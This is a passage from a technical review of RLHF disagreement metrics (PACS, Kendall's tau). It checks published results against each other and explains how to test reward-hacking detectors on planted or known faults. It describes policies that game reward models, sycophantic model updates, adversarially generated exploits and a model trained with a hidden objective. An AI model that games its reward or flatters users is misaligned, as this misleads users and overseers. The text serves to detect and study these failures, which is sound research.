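| Safety, random, δ = 1.6 | 1.35 | −0.28 | 0.026 |
| Safety, SHF-CAS, δ = 1.4 | 0.0003 | 1.00 | 0.0019 |
| Safety, SHF-CAS, δ = 1.5 | 0.036 | 0.97 | 0.32 |
| Safety, SHF-CAS, δ = 1.6 | 0.16 | 0.87 | 0.34 |
| Helpfulness, PPO | 1.85 | No possible value | 0.27 |
| Helpfulness, random, δ = 1.5 | 0.98 | 0.16 | 0.46 |
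| Helpfulness, SHF-CAS, δ = 1.5 | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.64 |

The values for plain PPO on safety fit well. Both are close to what unrelated scores would give.

The value of 0.0003 is inconsistent with a τ near zero. It means that the standardised rewards and log-probabilities are practically equal for almost every response, so the two rankings should nearly match. Near-ties could lower τ, but not that far. Even if seven of eight responses were practically tied and in random order, τ would still average 0.25 because the rankings would agree on where the eighth belongs.

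The PACS of 1.85 on helpfulness, by contrast, is too high. The formula that assumes a normal distribution gives only 1.60 even for a complete reversal. Without any assumption about the distribution, 1.85 still requires an average correlation of −0.71 or lower, but the published τ is positive.

The written discussion also contradicts the results. Liu and colleagues write that τ slightly decreases on safety as δ increases, and attribute this to subtle disagreements that remain once a model has become safer. In their results, τ for SHF-CAS instead rises from 0.0019 to 0.32 and then 0.34 with model labels, and from 0.0007 to 0.10 and then 0.11 with GPT-4o labels. Average PACS does rise with δ, as they write, so on safety PACS shows growing disagreement while τ shows growing agreement.

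One possible explanation is that some policies gave the same response every time. A prompt with eight identical responses can score zero on both metrics, so if this happened on nearly every prompt, both averages would be near zero.

Training can cause such a collapse. In *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026), Oh, Lee and colleagues trained Gemma 2B on labels from a reward model made by the group behind PKU-SafeRLHF. They checked 16 responses at several points during training. The average length fell from 206 characters to 59 after 200 steps and 4 after 300. From step 500, every response was empty. Yet the policy's win rate against its starting version, as judged by the reward model, rose from 50% to over 70%.

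Collapse would explain the SHF-CAS row with δ = 1.4, although the collapsed response is very unlikely to be a plain refusal, because the gold score of 1.59 indicates a much less safe response than the −2.90 at δ = 1.6. Collapse explains the other rows poorly. To produce a PACS of 0.16 and a τ of 0.34, the policy would have to collapse on about half of the prompts and have a correlation of about 0.9 with the gold reward on the rest. Collapse also cannot explain a PACS of 1.85, because it lowers the average.

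A different normalisation could explain both extremes. If the program subtracted each prompt's own mean but divided by a fixed standard deviation, such as one computed from the base model's responses, PACS would depend on how much the new policy's scores vary. Nearly identical responses would have a PACS near zero even if their order was random. Widely spread log-probabilities could give a high PACS even if both measures ranked the responses in the same order. For example, two responses with standardised rewards of 1 and −1 and log-probabilities of 3 and −3 would each have a PACS of 2.

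The sign of the gold score is another possible source of error. On safety, lower scores are better, so the score must be multiplied by −1 before either metric can use it as a reward. The description of the evaluation does not mention this step. Omitting it would reverse the meaning of τ on safety but would not explain the helpfulness results, where higher scores are better.

Only the code or more detailed results could settle this. The paper refers readers to an appendix for experimental details, tests of other cut-offs and numbers of responses, a comparison over three rounds and a closer analysis of conflicts. The AAAI page for Liu and colleagues' paper lists neither a supplement nor code.

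The gold rewards do not depend on these averages, so the advantage over random selection could be real even if the metric values are wrong. But SHF-CAS selects prompts with the same two metrics. If the selection program also used a different normalisation, a δ of 1.6 in this experiment would not correspond to 1.6 under the published formula. A developer should therefore choose δ from the distribution of scores in their own data, for example by taking the highest-scoring 2% of prompts.

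### Other ways to choose what to label

Beating random selection also does not show that conflict between policy and reward is the best way to choose examples for people to label. Active learning researchers, who study how to choose such examples, have proposed several other rules.

*Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) describes the original form of RLHF, in which developers train several reward models and ask people about the comparisons on which those models disagree most. This rule doesn't use the policy's probabilities. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) proposes favouring pairs with nearly equal rewards, since these are the most ambiguous. *CoAct* (2026) tests its method against rules based on the language model's uncertainty, either about what to write or about which of two responses is better.

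These rules can select different pairs. In the earlier example about Zulu soldiers, the reward model scores the wrong answer 6.2 points higher, which corresponds to 99.8% confidence under the Bradley-Terry formula. A rule that selects near-ties would never choose this pair, but a rule that selects conflicts would, because the policy prefers the other response. Labelling conflicts can therefore reveal confident errors by the reward model. However, a label that confirms a confident reward changes the reward model very little. For the Zulu pair, the training loss is 6.2 if the labeller disagrees with the reward model and 0.002 if the labeller agrees. The value of labelling conflicts therefore depends mainly on how many of the rewards are wrong.

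Oh and colleagues give a reason to be cautious about elaborate selection of any kind. They used online DPO, in which the current policy keeps generating new responses, a judge labels some pairs, and the policy trains on those labels. They compared two versions with the same number of labels. One picked pairs at random, and the other chose the prompts about which the policy was most uncertain, then the pairs with the largest difference in implicit reward. The policies had up to 7 billion parameters, and the judges were three reward models and three versions of GPT-5.

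Random selection usually did as well as active selection or better. With GPT-5 as the judge, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen policy won 54.7% of comparisons against its starting version with random selection and 49.0% with active selection. With the smaller GPT-5-mini as the judge of harmlessness and a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen policy, the figures were 85.1% and 66.4%. Active selection also took about 20 times as long per training cycle (181 seconds versus 9).

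Active selection did help in some settings where runs with random selection collapsed. When Gemma was trained for harmlessness on the reward model from the empty-response example, its accuracy on standard benchmarks fell by an average of 9.6 points with random selection and practically didn't change with active selection. Its average win rate was 76% with active selection and 55% with random selection, but this difference is uncertain because there were only three runs of each kind and both win rates varied by about 20 points between runs.

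The selection rule used only the policy's own scores, and its second step favoured pairs on which the policy already had a strong preference, so this was not a test of SHF-CAS. Oh and colleagues tested only one rule and note that others may behave differently. Their results still show that a plausible selection rule can do worse than random choice, so a developer should keep a randomly chosen group of pairs for comparison.

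### Relabelling, dropping or training on a conflict

A developer who finds a conflict can ask people for a new label, remove the example or train on it unchanged. The evidence seems to support all three. Liu and colleagues got better policies by relabelling. Lu and colleagues improved their policies by removing the prompts with the worst SEAM scores, which indicate bad responses that the reward model scores too highly. Huang and colleagues tend to leave out strong contradictions when they select pairs by M_AP, although their theoretical result supports training on the pairs where the policy is furthest from the reward. The best choice depends on how often the reward model is right when the two conflict and how much harm a mistake would do.

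Suppose training on a correct reward improves the policy by one unit and training on a wrong one harms it by three. Training on the conflicts is then better than dropping them only if more than 75% of their rewards are correct. If a wrong reward harms the policy only as much as a correct one improves it, the threshold falls to 50%. Relabelling the conflicts is better than either option if the labels are reliable and cheap enough, because it keeps the correct rewards and fixes the wrong ones.

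A small pilot can estimate the share of correct rewards. The developer has people judge two random samples of conflicts, one of responses that the reward model rates higher than the policy does and one of responses it rates lower. With 100 judgments in each group, the standard error of each estimate is at most 5 percentage points. If the reward model is right on 95% of the probable responses it penalises but only 40% of the improbable ones it favours, the developer can train on the first group and relabel the second.

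Relabelling makes most sense when errors are serious and qualified people can recognise them, for example when safety training covers a type of harm that was in neither network's earlier training data. Dropping a conflicting prompt would leave the reward model's error in place, and the policy could still learn the same bad behaviour from similar prompts that the metric did not flag. New labels can also correct the reward model on those similar prompts.

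Human labellers also make mistakes, and conflicts may be harder to judge than ordinary responses. Huang, Zong and colleagues warn in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* that models overfit to inconsistent labels when training treats disputed pairs the same as unanimous ones. Collecting several labels per pair reduces errors. If each labeller is right 75% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority vote is right 84% of the time with three labellers and 90% with five. Extra labels are more practical for a targeted method because it sends fewer pairs to labellers. If the labellers remain split, the pair should get less weight in training, or none.

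Step 5 of SHF-CAS fine-tunes the reward model on the conflict set alone. That set is an unusual sample of the data, so this could make the reward less accurate elsewhere. Mixing in some of the original pairs would reduce this risk if those pairs are good enough. Zhu, De Souza and colleagues (2025), in *When Can Proxies Improve the Sample Complexity of Preference Learning?*, point out that when expert data is scarce, as in medicine, education and law, it is often unclear whether adding proxy data helps. A developer can test whether the original pairs help by training reward models with and without them and comparing the models on held-out expert labels.

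Dropping conflicting examples is reasonable when data is plentiful, most conflicts are probably labelling errors and no single example matters much. General instruction data is often like this. Huang and colleagues generated extra pairs from 20,000 prompts and used M_AP to choose 30,000 pairs from the combined set. A Gemma model trained on these scored 2.3 points higher on AlpacaEval 2.0 and 3.4 points higher on Arena-Hard than one trained on the full UltraFeedback dataset of about 60,000 pairs. A developer can discard many pairs when new ones are this easy to produce. Dropping conflicts is riskier when they are concentrated in one topic, because the developer may then remove most of what the policy could learn about that topic from the reward model. In the safety experiment, for example, the reward model correctly penalised a harmful answer in a category that the policy had never seen.

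Training on a conflict without relabelling is reasonable when independent evidence supports the reward. This evidence can come from a program that checks a mathematical answer or runs code, or from a pilot in which people nearly always agree with the reward model. It is also reasonable when the reward model learned from good data on a subject missing from the base model's training, since conflicts are then the cases where the policy has most to learn. A high reward alone is not enough, because RSO favoured responses with high original rewards and did much worse than SHF-CAS on both tasks.

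## Testing a metric on known faults

Most of the evidence for disagreement metrics so far consists of examples and improvements in policies trained with them. An example, such as the harmful answer that received a reward of 3.91, shows that a disagreement can accompany a real fault. It does not show how often this happens, because the researchers chose which examples to print. A policy that improves after its developers relabel or drop the flagged cases is better evidence. But the gain may come from extra labels or a different amount of training, even if most of the flagged rewards were correct.

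A researcher has to run a metric on data with known faults to learn how many of the cases it flags are faulty and how many faulty cases it misses. Liu and colleagues had most of what this test requires, including withheld harm categories and a gold reward model, but their main results are the gold scores of the final policies rather than detection rates. Lu and colleagues had human judgments of a reward model's choices, but used them to show that errors were common rather than to check which errors SEAM finds.

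### Precision and recall

Suppose a developer has 10,000 prompts, and the reward model badly misjudges responses to 200 of them. A metric flags 500 prompts, including 120 of those 200.

| | Faulty | Sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 120 | 380 | 500 |
| Not flagged | 80 | 9,420 | 9,500 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

Precision is the share of flagged prompts that are faulty, here 120/500 = 24%. Recall is the share of faulty prompts that the metric flags, here 120/200 = 60%. Flagging 500 prompts at random would catch about 10 faults, for a precision of 2% and a recall of 5%. With the metric, reviewers read about four prompts for every fault they find, compared with 50 if they pick at random.

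Accuracy, the share of all prompts that a metric classifies correctly, is a poor measure here because a metric that never flags anything has an accuracy of 98%, higher than this metric's 95.4%.

Precision and recall both depend on the cut-off. A stricter cut-off usually raises precision and lowers recall. To compare metrics without choosing a cut-off, researchers often use the AUC (or AUROC), the probability that a random faulty case gets a higher score than a random sound one. It is 0.5 for a useless metric and 1 for a perfect one.

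Recall is hard to measure on ordinary data because someone has to find the faults that the metric missed. Suppose the developer doesn't know about the 80 missed faults and has people check 500 of the 9,500 unflagged prompts. They will find about four. If they find four, the 95% confidence interval for the number of missed faults runs from about 21 to 193, so recall could be anywhere from 38% to 85%. A researcher who planted the faults knows the total in advance and doesn't have to estimate it.

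### When faults are rare

The metric in the example flags 380 of the 9,800 sound prompts, a false positive rate of 3.9%. If the researcher had tested it on 200 faulty and 200 sound prompts, it would have flagged 120 of the faulty prompts and about 8 of the sound ones, and its precision would have been 94% instead of 24%. Balanced test sets are common because they need fewer labels, so a metric with high published precision may have lower precision on a real dataset.

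*When RLHF Fails* (Abahana, 2026) tested an early-warning system on data where faults were fairly rare. It compared responses from small policies, about the size of GPT-2, to the same prompts at successive points in training. A change counted as reward hacking if the learned reward rose while the score from a language-model judge fell. The paper then fitted a logistic regression to predict these cases from information available beforehand, including the reward, the judges' earlier scores, the reward model's uncertainty, the approximate KL divergence from the starting policy, and the response's length.

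The detector's AUC was 0.821. Only 6.6% of the 576 test cases were reward hacking, and at the cut-off used, recall was 78.9% and precision 16.7%. This means the detector flagged about 180 cases and caught 30 of the 38 faults, whereas flagging 180 cases at random would have caught about 12. A second model, a random forest, had nearly the same AUC (0.813) but caught only about four faults. AUC is therefore a poor guide to how a detector will perform at a particular cut-off.

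The test was also easier than a real deployment would be. Abahana divided the cases at random, so responses to the same prompt could appear in both the training and test data. A response with an unusually high judge score will also often be followed by a lower-scoring one by chance. The earlier score was one of the inputs, so the system may have partly learned to predict these drops. The reward and the KL divergence were inputs too, but the result does not show how much those two contribute on their own.

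In 3 of 12 training settings in the same experiment, reward hacking occurred on some prompts but did not show up in averages over all prompts. This is a reason to label prompts individually.

### Withholding categories

One way to create known faults is to remove a subject from the reward model's training data. The reward model should then make more mistakes on that subject, and a good metric should flag them.

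A researcher cannot tell which rewards are wrong from the category alone. Suppose 2,000 of 10,000 response pairs come from withheld categories. The reward model misranks 20% of those pairs and 5% of the other 8,000, which gives 400 errors in each group. A metric that perfectly identified the withheld categories would flag all 2,000 of their pairs and no others, so its precision in detecting errors would be 20% and its recall 50%. The researcher therefore needs a correct label for every pair, which a dataset such as PKU-SafeRLHF provides.

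### Using a gold reward

Gao and colleagues' 2022 setup, which pairs a gold reward with a proxy reward, can also supply labelled faults. A researcher samples responses from the base model, scores them with both rewards, and marks the pairs that the two rewards rank in opposite orders. The researcher then tests whether PACS or τ can identify the marked pairs from only the proxy reward and the base model's log-probabilities.

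More recent studies use stronger judges as the gold standard. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on medical and scientific questions. Each question came with a rubric, a list of criteria for a good answer. Another language model, called the verifier, judged which criteria each answer met, and the reward depended on those judgments. A panel of three leading models from different companies checked the same criteria but played no part in training.

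Every 25 training steps, the researchers took the criteria for which the policy had just started receiving credit and measured the share that all three panel members rejected. When GPT-4o-mini was the verifier, this share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on scientific ones. With GPT-OSS-120B, a stronger verifier, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend. The four runs produced 53,447 incorrect credits. Each comes from a known prompt and response, so they could serve as a test set for PACS. Requiring all three panel members to agree makes the labels more reliable, but it also counts disputed credits as correct.

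A gold standard can't reveal errors that it shares with the proxy. The panel in this study used the same rubrics as the verifier, so it could not detect a flaw in a rubric. Judges who did not see the rubric preferred the original model to one trained with the stronger verifier. Training had made answers more complete but less accurate, less concise and less relevant. If a metric had correctly flagged those answers, a test based on the panel would have counted many of the flags as false alarms.

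### Planting a bias

A researcher can also teach a reward model a specific mistake, for example by adding a harmless phrase to some responses in the preference data and marking those responses as preferred. The trained reward model should then overrate any response with the phrase, so the researcher knows exactly where the faults are. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly presents a testbed that adds chosen biases to a verifier, and an automated system for detecting the resulting reward hacking.

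The choice of rewarded phrase can decide the result for a disagreement metric. The base model assigns a high probability to a common phrase like "I hope this helps", so the higher reward may cause no conflict. An odd phrase lowers the log-probability sharply and should be easy to detect. A fair test would include both kinds. Common phrases are harder to detect and closer to the biases that reward models learn in ordinary training, such as a preference for confident language.

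Marks, Treutlein and colleagues planted a fault in a policy in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a language model to do whatever it believed reward models favour, including things that reward models favour by mistake, and asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. Three teams succeeded, and the fourth, which had no access to the model's weights or training data, did not. The exercise tested human auditors and their tools, not a disagreement metric. Such a metric might well show little conflict between this policy and a reward model with the same biases, because the policy had already learned to produce what such a reward model favours. It would be better to compare the reward model with the base model from before that training.

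### Learning from faults in deployment

Planted faults may be simpler than those that arise naturally, so incidents in deployed systems are valuable test cases. The GPT-4o update of April 2025 is a well-known example of sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI wrote that the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Results from automated evaluations and a trial with a small share of users looked good. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI's launch checks included no specific test for sycophancy.

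The account does not mention any comparison between the policy's probabilities and the rewards, so the incident is not evidence for or against disagreement metrics. OpenAI could still run such a metric on the earlier policy and the new reward signals, using prompts that led to sycophantic answers. Outsiders have access to neither the signals nor the policy. Even if the metric clearly flagged this update, that would be only one success. It would also need to be tested on updates that caused no trouble, because flagging this one would be weak evidence if the metric also flagged half of those.

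Collections of labelled cases allow larger tests. *RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) combines parts of eleven public datasets into a benchmark with 92,761 entries. It includes examples that researchers wrote or deliberately elicited and others that arose without any instruction to cheat. Six language models read 5,021 of the responses and estimated how likely each was to be reward hacking. The best had an AUC of 0.962, an accuracy of 93.1% and a false positive rate of 3.5%. That rate would produce 343 false alarms among the 9,800 sound prompts in the example above. Even if the model caught all 200 faults, its precision would be only about 37%.

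On the two datasets in which a model uses tools over many steps, the four strongest models with complete results were 10.7 to 15.9 percentage points less accurate than on the others, and the share of faults they caught was 25 to 28 points lower. Quan and colleagues caution that these datasets also differ from the others in length, subject and labelling method, so tool use may not be the cause. They also compute the AUC for each dataset and report the average, because a detector can get a high combined AUC by telling the datasets apart. The best model's average was 0.943.

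These detectors use only the text and do not compare a policy with a reward model. Many entries in the benchmark have only one hacked and one clean response, which is too few for PACS, so a researcher would have to sample more responses to each prompt. Many of the coding examples also exploit a test program rather than a learned reward model, so PACS would have no reward model to compare with the policy.

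### Detectors with published error rates

Researchers have published tests of several other detectors on known faults. None of these detectors measures quite what PACS and τ measure, but the tests show how one could evaluate those two metrics.

The Evaluator Stress Test, a method from 2026, changes features of a response that should not affect its quality, such as formatting, and checks whether the evaluator's score changes anyway. On 1,200 human-labelled alignment cases, its precision was 74.2% and its recall 78.6%, so it raised about 35 false alarms for every 100 real faults it flagged. Estimating its precision on other data requires knowing how common faults were in the test. If half of the 1,200 cases were faulty, the false positive rate was 27%, and precision on the 10,000 prompts in the example would fall to about 6%. The method examines the evaluator and does not need the policy's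 probabilities.

*Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) trains two models against each other. The Hacker writes responses that get a high reward without deserving it. The Auditor is a classifier trained to detect those responses from the reward model's internal activations, the numbers it computes just before the final score. The Hacker also gets a penalty when the Auditor flags a response, so it has to find exploits that are harder to detect.

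To test the Auditor, the researchers collected 500 genuine and 500 exploitative responses, all with high rewards. The reward model scored the two groups almost equally, at 0.91 and 0.89 on average. The Auditor's average probability that a response was genuine was 0.89 for the genuine responses and 0.21 for the exploits. GPT-4, which saw only the text, averaged 0.78 and 0.34. The next table shows the Auditor's error rates with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, and what its precision would be if only 2% of responses were exploits.

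| Fault | Genuine responses flagged | Exploits missed | Precision if 2% are exploits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 6.8% | 8.6% | 22% |
| Excessive length | 4.4% | 6.8% | 30% |
| Cheating on code tests | 5.6% | 5.2% | 26% |

Another experiment in the same paper gives the Auditor an average AUC of 0.82, which is too low to fit these error rates. On sycophancy, the Auditor flags 91.4% of exploits and leaves 93.2% of genuine responses unflagged. For a random pair of one exploit and one genuine response, the chance that it flags only the exploit, and so ranks the two correctly, is 0.914 × 0.932 = 85%. The AUC must therefore be at least 0.85 on sycophancy, and likewise at least 0.89 on the other two faults. The two sets of results probably come from different test data, and 0.82 is the safer guide to how the Auditor would do on new examples.

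The labels may also have made the Auditor's task easier. The genuine responses came from the preference dataset and the exploits from the Hacker, so a classifier could do well partly by recognising who wrote the text. Mixing writers would distort PACS too, so a better test set would take both sound and faulty responses from the same policy.

The Auditor did worse on kinds of fault it had not been trained on. When it trained on sycophancy and was tested on excessive length, or the reverse, the AUC was 0.75 to 0.77. When it trained on either of these and was tested on cheating in code tests, or the reverse, the AUC was 0.55 to 0.62, not far above chance. PACS needs no training on examples, which may make it less dependent on the type of fault, but this can only be confirmed by testing it on several types.

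The paper also includes a control that helps show what a detector adds to training. With the Llama model, ordinary PPO produced sycophantic answers 67.6% of the time. Reducing the reward for responses that the Auditor suspected lowered this to 36.4%. Retraining the reward model on the Hacker's responses, without the Auditor, lowered it to 43.1%, so new training data alone achieved nearly four fifths of the reduction.

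### Detectors that use the policy's probabilities

Two of the methods use the policy itself and so come closer to disagreement metrics. The first comes from the group behind the Auditor. In *IR³*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) try to reconstruct the reward a policy learned during training. They train a network to pick out one response from the trained policy among several from the policy before training. The network's score then estimates the log of the ratio between the two policies' probabilities. Up to a constant for each prompt and a factor of β, this is the implicit reward from earlier sections, but the method needs only sampled text, not log-probabilities.

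A second network, called a sparse autoencoder, splits the reconstructed reward into features that people can interpret, such as length. The method flags a feature if its average contribution on known examples of reward hacking is more than two standard deviations above its usual contribution. For example, if a feature normally contributes 0.3 points with a standard deviation of 0.2, and contributes 0.9 points on the hacked examples, it is three standard deviations above normal, so the method flags it.

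Beigi and colleagues tested this on synthetic over-optimisation, excessive length and unnecessary refusals. The AUC was 0.86 to 0.91, compared with 0.58 to 0.79 for flagging responses by their proxy reward. They also report a precision above 90%. In the abstract, this is the precision in identifying the features responsible for hacking, but in the introduction it is the precision in detecting hacked responses. A developer who wants to estimate the number of false alarms needs the second.

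*IR³* examines how training changed the policy, so it can only find faults after the policy has learned them. It also needs some examples of hacking. PACS and τ use the base model and the reward before training and need no such examples. The reward that *IR³* reconstructs could still complement them. If PACS flagged a type of response before training, and the corresponding feature later had an unusually large effect on the policy, the developer would know that the conflict had affected what the policy learned.

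The second method is a measure that Mahmoud and colleagues call the self-internalization gap. They sample answers from the policy while it can see the rubric, then compute how likely the same policy finds those answers with and without the rubric. The gap is

$$\Delta = \text{average of}\;\big[\bar\ell(y\mid x) - \bar\ell(y\mid x,\text{rubric})\big],$$

where ℓ̄ is the per-token log-probability. If the average is −1.00 without the rubric and −0.80 with it, the gap is −0.20. As training teaches the policy to meet the criteria unprompted, the gap should move towards zero.

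Within each of the four training runs, the gap had a correlation of 0.91 to 0.97 with the panel's reward. The timing of the peaks is better evidence than these correlations, because any two quantities that rise early in training and then level off will be strongly correlated. In every run, the gap peaked within 100 training steps of the panel's reward, whereas the verifier's reward was highest at or near the end. A developer who watched the gap would have stopped training at about the right time without needing a panel. However, the gap does not include any reward, and it is a single number for the whole policy, so it cannot identify faulty responses or prompts.

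### Checking a reward model against human labels

*SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) audited an open-source reward model directly against human preferences, using about 160,800 pairs of responses from Anthropic's data on helpfulness and harmlessness. It compared versions of the model from before and after training on these pairs. Training raised the model's agreement with the human choices from 57% to 74%, but in 8% of pairs the model agreed with the human choice before training and not after.

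Many of these apparent errors may be errors in the labels. GPT-4 Turbo judged the same pairs and had no preference in 73% of them. Where it had one, it agreed with the human choice on 86% of the pairs that both versions of the reward model ranked as the humans did, but on only 34% of the pairs that neither version ranked that way. Calculating from the published figures gives roughly 38% agreement with the humans in the cases where the trained reward model contradicted them. GPT-4 Turbo and the reward model may share a bias, as the previous sections showed, but Revel and colleagues also read the pairs and found that the two responses were often hard to tell apart.

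Labelling errors are a problem for any test that takes one human label per pair as the truth. Suppose a metric flags 100 pairs on which the reward model contradicts the label, and the label is wrong in 40 of them. The measured precision is 100%, but the true precision is 60%. Testing only on pairs where several labellers agree would reduce the problem.

The audit also checked whether superficial changes affect the reward model. A language model rewrote a random 1% of the pairs in a different tone while keeping the meaning, and the reward model's agreement with the human choices fell from 74% to 71%. Only changes in how positive the text sounded had a statistically significant effect, and it was small.

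The table compares what these methods examine.

| Method | What it examines | What it detects | Compares policy and reward? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator Stress Test | How scores react to superficial changes | Responses that exploit the evaluator | No |
| Adversarial Reward Auditing | The reward model's internal activations | Responses with undeserved high rewards | No |
| IR³ | The change in the policy during training | Features and responses linked to hacking | Partly, through a reconstructed reward |
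| Self-internalization gap | The policy's probabilities with and without a rubric | The point at which training stops helping | No |
| SEAL | Rewards and human choices | Pairs that the reward model misranks | No |

So none of these results gives a precision or recall for the disagreement between a base model's probabilities and a reward model's scores.

### Baselines for a fair test

A test of PACS or τ should compare it with simpler methods that flag the same number of cases, including at least random choice. In the opening example, a metric that catches 120 faults is clearly better than chance, but there would be no reason to use it if a simpler method caught 150.

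Response length is the next baseline, because summed log-probabilities fall with length and many reward models have a length bias. In the Auditor experiments, ordinary PPO increased the Llama model's average response from 142 to 341 tokens when length was the fault. A word count would probably detect much of that increase.

A reward-model ensemble, which flags the responses its members disagree on most, is a stronger competitor to PACS, though it takes more computation. But reward models trained on the same data tend to learn the same biases, and Beigi and colleagues give this as the reason an ensemble-based defence did poorly against sycophancy and cheating on code. Every member of the ensemble will learn a bias planted in the preference data, so planting one is a good way to test whether the base model's probabilities add anything.

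Flagging the pairs with the smallest reward margins is even simpler. If the Bradley-Terry probabilities are accurate, the reward model is wrong on 47.5% of pairs with a margin of 0.1 and on only 4.7% of pairs with a margin of 3. This baseline will be hard to beat if every misranked pair counts as a fault. But an error on a pair with a tiny margin has little effect on training, and disagreement metrics are supposed to find errors with large margins. The researcher should decide before the test how large an error has to be to count, and report the results for large errors separately.

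The proxy reward should also be one of the baselines. If it equals the gold reward plus an independent error of the same variance, its correlation with that error is 0.71, so responses with high proxy rewards tend to be overrated. In the same setup, signed PACS computed with random numbers in place of the log-probabilities still has a correlation of 0.5 with the error, even though it uses nothing from the language model.

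A researcher can check for this by shuffling the log-probabilities among the responses to each prompt and computing the metric again. If the metric does no better with the real log-probabilities than with the shuffled ones, its success comes entirely from the reward.
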